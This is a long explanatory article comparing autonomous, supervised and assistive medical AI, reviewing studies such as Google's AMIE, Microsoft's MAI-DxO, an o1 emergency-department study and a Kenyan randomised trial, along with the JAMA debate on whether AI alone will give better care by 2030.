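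Both studies used people pretending to be ill. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, accept that only studies with real patients can show whether the system is useful in practice. Real patients have used a text version in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), with a doctor watching each chat live. A nationwide randomised study is under way.

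### How an AI could earn more freedom

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that AI should earn autonomy rather than receive it because a model did well on a test. In their scheme, the AI starts by flagging possible problems. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations, which people review. It may act directly only after there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably, and then only in a few defined situations and under supervision. All three work at a health technology company, and one also has a post elsewhere. They present the scheme as a framework and report no trial results.

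They list questions to ask before each step, including what evidence is enough, which errors are disproportionately dangerous and whether the AI is overloading its reviewers, but they don't supply the thresholds. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) says a clinic should also set its pass marks in advance, name the people responsible and have a way to go back. Without a pass mark, a clinic that has already paid for the system could justify accepting almost any result.

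Some errors should count far more than others, because an AI with a good average can still be dangerous if its mistakes fall on the sickest patients. In the co-clinician study, the AI came close to the doctors on general ratings of its diagnoses and plans but missed more red flags than they did. A sensible threshold would count missed emergencies separately, so that polite, thorough handling of minor complaints could not make up for them.

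Serious errors are rare, so it takes many cases to show that an AI's rate of them is low. If an AI handles *n* cases without a serious error, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Even if AMIE had made no serious errors on its 60 vignettes, its true rate could still have been as high as one in 20. To show a rate below one in 1,000, a clinic would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error, each checked carefully enough to catch any that occurred. A new version of the model may make some of that evidence obsolete, which does not happen with a trainee doctor.

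That much checking could use up the time the AI was meant to save. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that clinicians who review every message get tired and make errors, while occasional, unplanned review misses important failures. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest having cheap models sort the cases, better models screen them and the best models examine the doubtful ones. People would review only the cases that remained risky or unresolved.

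This depends on the screening models catching problems, but they are bad at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite research in which AI judges did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. If a note leaves out the advice to seek emergency care when chest pain returns, the judge may pass it and no person will review it. They recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged cases. They would ask for more evidence for changes that could do more harm, reach more patients or be harder to reverse.

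Some people would build these stages into a licensing system. In one proposal, which a researcher described to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing exams. It would then work in a clinic with clinicians reviewing its cases, much as new doctors do in residency. Its licence would cover only certain tasks and expire after a year or two. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) also discusses licensing, in a version that would let a board put an AI on probation or revoke its licence. Axios reported that a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper in August 2026 raised the idea of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated.

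Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, applies the same thinking to prescribing. Bertalan Mesko, who writes as The Medical Futurist, sets four requirements:

- The AI needs a defined scope, such as renewing prescriptions for people with stable chronic conditions.
- Studies that follow patients forward in time must show results at least comparable to established practice, including side effects and drug interactions.
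- The AI must recognise when to call a human, for instance when a patient's kidney function has recently worsened.
- The law must make clear who is liable for harm.

More testing could satisfy the first three, but only lawmakers, courts and insurers can settle the fourth. So an AI could be good enough to prescribe and still not be allowed to. Mesko expects narrow uses first, as in Utah's pilots, and thinks broad autonomous prescribing may be a decade away. Mesko also asked LinkedIn followers to predict when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention, but not whether it should. Of the 348 who answered, 36% said never and 34% said in two to five years.

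### Too little supervision or too much

People who want the doctor in charge fear that supervision will become a formality. The AI saves money by using less of a doctor's time, so a clinic saves more when reviews are shorter. A doctor who has approved 200 good notes also has little reason to read the next one closely, and automation bias makes a careful reading even less likely.

Reviewers in the AMIE trial thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit, which suggests they were reading the notes critically. But they knew they were in a study, and 20 of them shared 180 cases, a very different workload from a daily queue. Clinics could monitor whether doctors are still reviewing carefully by recording how long they spend on each case and how often they change the AI's plan. However, doctors may change fewer plans because the AI has improved or because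 they have stopped reading. Having a second clinician check a random sample, without seeing the first doctor's verdict, would help show which is happening.

Supporters of autonomous AI object that supervision wastes a better decision-maker. Some of them, writing in JAMA, expect AI alone to outperform doctors. They argue that once AI is reliably better at a task, adding a doctor tends to make results worse, Medical Economics reports. AMIE's 13 worsened diagnoses fit that argument.

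One reply is that the AI has to be better at the task in question, and an AI that diagnoses well may still miss a suicidal patient. Another is that accuracy does not settle who should decide. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they still want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Rodman co-wrote the AMIE and co-clinician papers, so not everyone developing these systems sees supervision as a temporary stage.

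Those who see supervision as temporary can accept much of the objection. If a doctor's review makes a task worse, they should want to drop the review for that task. A supervised clinic can collect some evidence on whether review helps by keeping the AI's original plan and having independent doctors compare it with the edited one, as Google did. But the patient receives only the edited plan, so nobody learns how the original would have turned out. To find out, the clinic would have to let some patients follow the AI's plan without a doctor's changes. Ideally, it would choose those patients at random and start with tasks where a mistake is easy to reverse.

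## The case that AI alone will give better care

In August 2026, four authors argued in JAMA that patients may soon get better care if no doctor changes the AI's plan. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, angered many doctors. Two of the four work at the University of Pennsylvania: Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. The other two are the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal.

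The essay covers five tasks that the authors call cognitive: getting relevant information from the patient, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors lose skill by relying on it.
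3. Where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, adding the doctor makes the results worse than the AI's own.
4. AI alone will therefore give the best care in some workflows, and maybe many, by about 2030.

The claim about AI's present ability is based on published comparisons, most of which used simulated patients. Researchers have also found that adding a person can worsen AI's performance, but their experiments used older models. The widening gap and the 2030 date are forecasts. If AI were already consistently better than doctors at a task, the authors could recommend AI alone for it today. They say only that medicine is "rapidly approaching" that point, so their conclusion also depends on AI continuing to improve.

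### The evidence the authors cite

Emanuel and Baker-Butler say they reviewed every article since January 2024 comparing doctors with AI. The table gives one result for each task. The results come from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), and the costs come from Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

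| Task | Test and measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the patient | 159 consultations with actors; favourable ratings for drawing out the complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | 377 complex cases; correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases; average cost per case | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Treatment | 159 consultations with actors; appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
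| Chronic disease | Adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes; median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Google's AMIE produced the results with actors, OpenAI's o3 model made the diagnoses, and a Microsoft system chose the tests. The Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as the doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison probably understates how well they do in practice. Only the insulin trial, from 2023, treated real patients.

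However, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. epocrates reports that the authors dismiss it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but points out that the models behind the authors' favourite results are now out of date too. That matters less, because if an old model beat doctors, its successor probably would as well, whereas a model's loss to doctors in 2023 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. Newer models do not solve the other problem with these studies, which is that an actor or a written case is easier to deal with than a sick person.

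A few studies since 2024 found that doctors did as well as or better than AI at some tasks, such as diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and cases with unusual features. LLMs can also behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail.

### Why a doctor might make the result worse

The claim that doctors can make AI worse matters most for the copilot model, because a doctor could accept the rest of the essay and still want to check the AI's work. The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that working together improved results where people did better than AI, but adding a person lowered performance where AI did better. In one medical example, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%.

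One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer's advice even after learning it is more accurate than one's own judgment. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. A doctor with this tendency will overrule the AI too often. Another argument is that doctors will become worse at checking the AI as they lose skill, and endoscopists who worked with AI during colonoscopies are cited as evidence.

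Emanuel explained the problem with numbers in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. The earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 cases follows a general rule. If the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly changes a share *w* of the AI's correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

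*w* × (1 − *e*) < *c* × *e*.

If a doctor catches half of the AI's errors and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, review does more harm than good once the doctor wrongly overrules more than about one in 18 of the AI's correct decisions. At Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about one in 2,000, and few people could be that restrained. But his figure was an illustration, and the diagnostic score in the table is only 60%. At that level, a doctor has plenty of errors to catch, provided they can recognise them.

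The authors also compare medicine to chess. A computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no unaided person has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. For some years people working with computers could still beat computers alone, but by 2017 that advantage had gone. Chess suits computers unusually well because both players can see everything on the board, whereas in medicine a patient may forget or hide a symptom.

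The paper makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that AI and doctors still work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Its rule therefore applies to one task at a time, and only once AI is clearly better than doctors at that task. The rule also covers doctors on the loop, so it counts against the supervised model as well as the copilot model.

### What the 2030 forecast means

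The essay predicts that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready to be deployed" for some medical work by 2030. This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and hospitals might not be using it by then. A later opinion piece for STAT, which Emanuel again wrote with Baker-Butler, has a firmer title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026).

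Emanuel replies to critics who point to weaknesses in today's systems that the forecast is for four years ahead, and asks whether they really expect AI not to be far better than doctors by then (IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a Wired article). The oncologist Vinay Prasad also finds the forecast plausible. He notes that AI already proves mathematical results no person could, and says he is surprised that anyone would call it impossible for AI to make some medical decisions better than most doctors.

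In a slower forecast described by Axios, people stay involved in decisions for another five years, while automated systems take over jobs such as refilling prescriptions and interpreting routine lab tests. Within a decade, regulators would approve systems that make clinical decisions alone in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios". Both forecasts could be right, since the essay's is about what AI will be able to do rather than what regulators will approve.

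### Patients who have no doctor to see

A separate argument for autonomous AI is based on access to care. For someone who would wait weeks for an appointment, or who has no doctor at all, AI only has to be better than waiting, searching the web or doing nothing, which is a much lower standard than being better than a good doctor. The World Health Organization's forecast of a global shortage of health workers suggests that many people will be in this position.

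Requiring a doctor to approve every case also limits how many patients AI can help, a limit that AI acting alone does not have. The time that reviewers saved in the AMIE trial would let each doctor deal with about two-thirds more patients. That would be a big improvement for a clinic with a long waiting list, but it would not help a district without a doctor.

Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, describes AI as "near free expertise" and says it can improve cost, quality and access together. But near-free expertise may not make care cheaper. The forecast in Axios is that costs will fall only once payment depends on patients' results. Patients also need more than advice. If the AI tells the woman with chest discomfort to get an ECG, she still needs somewhere to have one.

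How much AI could improve care is uncertain. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports a claim by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. That range measures what AI can do, not whether patients would fare better. The article also reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", though a second opinion is most useful to people who have already seen a doctor.

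The argument from access is strongest where there is no doctor, and gives little reason to remove one who is already there. It also assumes that AI does not keep people from better care. Suppose a woman with chest discomfort thinks she has indigestion. An AI might save her life by sending her to hospital. Telling her she is right would do no good if she was going to stay at home anyway, and could kill her if she was about to call an ambulance.

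### What the authors exclude and what they want changed

The argument for AI alone excludes physical procedures such as surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy, because robots cannot yet do them alone. "AI alone" therefore means that the AI does the thinking without a doctor. In the woman's case, the AI would question her, choose the ECG and troponin test, interpret the results and recommend treatment. A person would attach the electrodes and take the blood, and if she had a blocked artery, a doctor would open it.

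Emanuel also accepts that hospitals need skilled doctors for power cuts and cyberattacks. This is in tension with the prediction that doctors will lose skill. If AI does most of the diagnosing for ten years, doctors who step in during an outage may be badly out of practice. Hospitals would have to keep some doctors trained for outages, and the cost of that training would need to be counted against AI alone.

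The essay calls for urgent work on several parts of the health system:

- **Payment.** Insurers have no category for care without a clinician, so a clinic that used AI alone might not get paid.
- **Regulation.** Current rules assume that a person supervises the AI, and regulators would have to decide when it is ready to treat patients without one.
- **Liability.** Someone must be responsible when the AI makes a mistake, as Emanuel says it inevitably will.
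- **Training.** Medical schools still teach tasks that the authors expect AI to take over. Emanuel wants more attention to empathy and to the psychological and social side of care.

Baker-Butler told Southwick that health system leaders have their "heads in the sand" and that the essay was meant to make them plan for tasks where AI alone does better.

### The authors' financial interests

Both Khoslas could profit if regulators allowed autonomous AI. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, the online primary care company his son Neal runs. Neal Khosla has written that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at medicine's core cognitive work. Emanuel and Baker-Butler work at a university.

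In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla discloses an investment in a primary care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. He writes that this model may be "a perfectly good way to deliver medicine", but he wants medicine to experiment with putting AI in control.

Prasad replies that most people who write essays in JAMA profit from what they recommend, and says a rebuttal from someone with no conflict of interest is always welcome. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, Kolata quotes a Dr. Chen, who has not worked with AI companies, raising the similar question of when it is time to "get out of the way and let a computer take over". The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay relies on and which it dismisses, but they don't show whether it is right.

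### First objections and the authors' replies

Robert Wachter, who ranks AI-aided doctors above AI alone, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has well-prepared facts. But he argues that doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatment, and compares them to doormen, whose value people may notice only after replacing them. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who say that keeping an unnecessary doorman kills nobody, whereas doctors get about 12 million diagnoses wrong each year. They prefer a comparison with cars, and say that people driving with automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

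The 12 million figure shows that doctors make mistakes, but not that AI would make fewer with the same patients. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, and he wants better data for comparison. He also expects the public to be "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". AI might therefore have to be much safer than doctors before people accept it, even if a slightly safer AI would save lives.

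Prasad suggests that oncologists spend perhaps 5% of their week talking about the end of life. A nurse with a good bedside manner might do this just as well. This is a fair answer to the claim that every patient needs a doctor for comfort and human contact, but it is less convincing where a patient's trust in the doctor changes the decision.

The most serious objection is that few of the studies involved real patients. Eric Topol said this leaves AI's superiority "unproven", and the AMA's John Whyte added that some of the studies contradict the authors' conclusion. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in clinics, and says a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment is holding it back. That explains why few clinics have let AI act alone, but not the lack of studies in which an AI records its own decision while a doctor treats the patient as usual, since those need no new law.

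Whyte and Wachter point to an Oxford study in which ordinary people got poor results from chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing somebody else's case. One participant changed "the worst headache of their life" to a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, questioned patients through a structured online chat. Physicians Practice reports that the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the doctors, who had access to them.

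A reader of Prasad's post objects that a doctor has nothing to add in a written test because an expert has already checked the facts, whereas in a clinic the doctor may be the only one checking whether the record is true. In this study, the Cedars-Sinai AI had to gather its own facts and still scored higher. But the study graded recommendations, and Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on steps like these do not always mean healthier patients.

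## How well AI diagnoses, in tests and with real patients

How well an AI diagnoses depends heavily on who gathered the facts. In a written case, a doctor has already chosen the facts that matter, while a hospital record contains whatever busy staff had time to type. A patient may leave out the most important symptom, or book an appointment about one problem and want to talk about another. So far, AI has beaten doctors by the widest margins on written cases and by narrower ones on hospital records. In a Boston clinic with real patients, AI and doctors diagnosed about equally well.

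### Very hard cases, with a price on every test

The Microsoft system that the JAMA article cites for keeping testing costs low is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Its developers wanted to evaluate it on something closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in Lapid (2026), *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

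The team took 304 consecutive teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how each one becomes a test:

1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, such as a woman of 29 with a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil who has not improved on antibiotics.
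2. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, holds the whole case file and reveals only what they ask for. It refuses vague requests. If the published case has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.
4. Each test adds its price, taken from a US health system's list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.
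5. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

Doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper model's replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on five.

MAI-DxO has a single LLM play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart, while Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper ones. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong, and Dr. Checklist catches mistakes such as naming tests that don't exist. After a debate, the panel agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

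In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, run without the panel, suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him. It ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

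Microsoft published its latest results in Science in October 2026. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the 304 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

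In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers told 21 doctors not to look anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that textbooks, imaging and colleagues are central to how doctors work. Doctors who could use references scored 36%, which was 14 points higher than without them, but the AI was still 47 points ahead. Nobody has tested how much consulting colleagues would have helped.

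The comparison doctors were also generalists working alone. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 were primary care doctors, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. The results therefore show that MAI-DxO beats a generalist at the hardest diagnoses. A hospital that already has the right specialists would learn more from a comparison with them.

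The AI's score is unlikely to be the result of published cases being in its training data. In 2025, the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended.

A bigger problem is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had something trivial. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would lose no points on these cases, but in a family doctor's practice it would send many people for needless scans. On the emergency cases, which partly test for this problem, the doctors' score rose by 11 points and the AI's fell slightly, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 33. It could shrink further on everyday complaints, such as the coughs and sore backs that most clinics mainly see.

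When the underlying model is already strong, the panel of roles mainly saves money. In the 2025 version, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, its accuracy rose to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average cost fell to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. The dollar figures are rough and leave out the discomfort, delay and risk of testing.

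The next test will be in the emergency waiting room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Actors and copied hospital records

In several other tests, the AI has to gather some of the facts itself. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment published in Nature Medicine in 2026, collects the main comparisons, four of which are shown in the table. The three tests with actors used Google's AMIE.

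| Test | Comparison doctors | Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 typed consultations with actors | 20 in primary care | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 78% | 66% |
| Typed consultations with actors who shared skin photographs, ECGs and documents | 19 in primary care | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 80% | 68% |
| 100 cases with actors, each over several visits | 21 in primary care | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 95% | 72% |
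| 311 emergency cases rebuilt from hospital records | 10 in internal medicine, radiology, and blood and cancer medicine | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |

The actors who play patients in these tests answer questions, so the tests measure whether the AI asks good ones. But an actor knows the script and has no reason to hide a drinking problem, as a real patient might. The doctors also had to type, which few of them do with patients, and this probably lowered their scores.

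In the test built from hospital records, an AI agent could look up information and order investigations in a copy of a record system. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. However, the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and none of the comparison doctors specialised in emergency medicine. A computer wrote the patients' answers from their discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong, so the answers may have been clearer and more relevant than what patients say on arrival.

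A model that scores well on diagnosis can still give unsafe advice. A benchmark called NOHARM tested 31 LLMs on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the responses could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on other medical tests. A 2026 paper in JAMA Network Open, as described by the market research company M3 Global Research, found that LLMs tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several conditions were possible. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger is meant to prevent this error, so better design may reduce it.

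### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel reported in Science on six experiments with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Some used written cases, including 143 from the New England Journal of Medicine (summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026). One used the records of 76 real patients from Beth Israel's emergency department.

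For each of those patients, o1 and two experienced doctors gave a second opinion at three points, from triage to admission, using only the unedited record available at that moment. At triage, when the record contains the least information, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the better of the two doctors. Human Progress, which quotes Science's news report, gives a range of roughly 50% to 55% for the doctors.

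Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lung and improved before getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medicine was failing. The AI identified a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, and correctly suggested that the lupus had inflamed the patient's heart.

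The same model had a much larger lead over doctors in the other experiments, which used written cases. It scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors, and 89% for choosing how to manage patients, against 34%. The scales differ, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that written cases exaggerate AI's lead. On real records, the lead was only nine patients out of 76, and with so few patients, the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

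Neither the AI nor the two doctors saw the patients, so the doctors lost the advantage of being able to see, for example, that someone is grey and short of breath. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can give a useful second opinion from the notes, which is how the copilot model would use it. It is much weaker evidence that the AI could replace the doctor who wrote the notes. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the AI would have done so well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

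None of the researchers thinks the results support replacing doctors. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, had no part in the work and called the model "possibly ready for prime time". He said the open question was how to bring it into clinics in ways that improve care.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes how Google and Beth Israel tried AMIE with patients at a large primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient typed to AMIE from home up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history, then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. A doctor watched the whole chat by screen-sharing and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice could cause harm, or if the patient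 asked. The doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

One hundred patients finished a chat, and 98 of them then attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed each patient's record, including test results and specialists' notes, to decide the final diagnosis.

AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. In the simulated trial of delayed review, the corresponding figure for first place was 81.7% after a doctor's edits. The versions of AMIE and the cases were different, but real complaints are often vaguer than vignettes, and some clear up before anyone finds the cause.

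Doctors who did not know which plan was whose then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, most of whom were doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Nobody treated a patient according to AMIE's plan, which the researchers had kept from patients and clinicians.

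The comparison was unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient, order tests and see the medical record, while AMIE had only a typed conversation. The clinicians could also read AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment. Of the 60 who returned a survey about a visit, 16 had not had time to look at AMIE's material, so most of the 60 probably did. If a clinician got the correct diagnosis from AMIE's list, it counted as correct for both.

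This also affects the 90% figure. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer was a clinician's judgment. A clinician who had read AMIE's suggestions and agreed with one of them would have made AMIE look right. AMIE's accuracy tended to be somewhat higher in those 52 cases, but it was still high in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The study gives no accuracy figure for the clinicians, because in many cases their diagnosis was the standard for accuracy.

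No supervising doctor had to stop any of the 100 chats, though with so few chats the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Supervisors spoke up three times: once to ask more questions to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek urgent care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one.

The patients were also unlikely to be difficult cases. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could not use a computer in English. Even so, two people who had booked for other reasons turned out during the chat to want help with pregnancy or mental health. An AI working without a doctor would often see such patients.

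This evidence is encouraging for AI that sees patients under supervision, because ordinary people gave AMIE enough information to produce a sound list of diagnoses. It gives less support to the argument that AI alone is better, because AMIE roughly matched clinicians at diagnosis and its plans were worse in two ways that patients and insurers would notice.

All of these patients, and the 76 in the emergency study, came from one academic hospital, Beth Israel. The records behind the 311 rebuilt emergency cases also came from there, and Microsoft plans to run its study there. The hospital's doctors and record-keeping may not be typical.

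### Checking clinicians' work in Kenya

The largest studies with real patients come from Penda Health, the chain of Nairobi clinics where an AI checker runs in the background and shows green, yellow or red. The AI never talks to the patient. Clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, make the decisions and can ignore the warnings.

In 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* compared visits with and without an AI tool, 39,849 in all, at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated samples of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of how they fared showed no clear difference. Some authors worked at Penda and others at OpenAI, whose model ran the tool.

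Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and left 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from what happened to each patient rather than from patients' impressions.

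Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool judged that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans, epocrates reports. But according to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes the tool as safe.

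Several things could explain why better decisions did not produce healthier patients. About 98% of patients did well in both groups, and many of them probably had infections that would have cleared up whatever the clinician did. The reviewers also relied on the clinicians' notes. A clinician who knows that software is reading the notes may write fuller ones, and so look like a better diagnostician without treating patients differently.

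Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until the tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning, she says, "that child would have just gone home". If he had then seemed well for two weeks, a trial like this one might have recorded his treatment as a success.

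The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, each had roughly 100 treatment failures. A simple calculation then puts the tool's effect between about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and about 0.8 more. The real range is wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. So the tool could have prevented a fifth of failures or done some harm.

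The effect might differ elsewhere. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution that richer countries, where the standard of care is already high, need their own evaluation. A checker has fewer errors to catch there. However, the trial tested a model from early 2025, and a current one might give better warnings.

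### When the patient has only a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before, or instead of, seeing a clinician. The Oxford trial that critics cited against the JAMA essay tested how well this works. Andrew Bean and colleagues, who published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026, gave doctor-written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Each person had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from looking after it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

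When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Most of the loss in accuracy happened in the conversation. People left out details that mattered, and the models often failed to ask for them. In many chats the model mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but the person did not pick it. A doctor can usually tell which of five suggested conditions deserves attention, but someone without training may not be able to.

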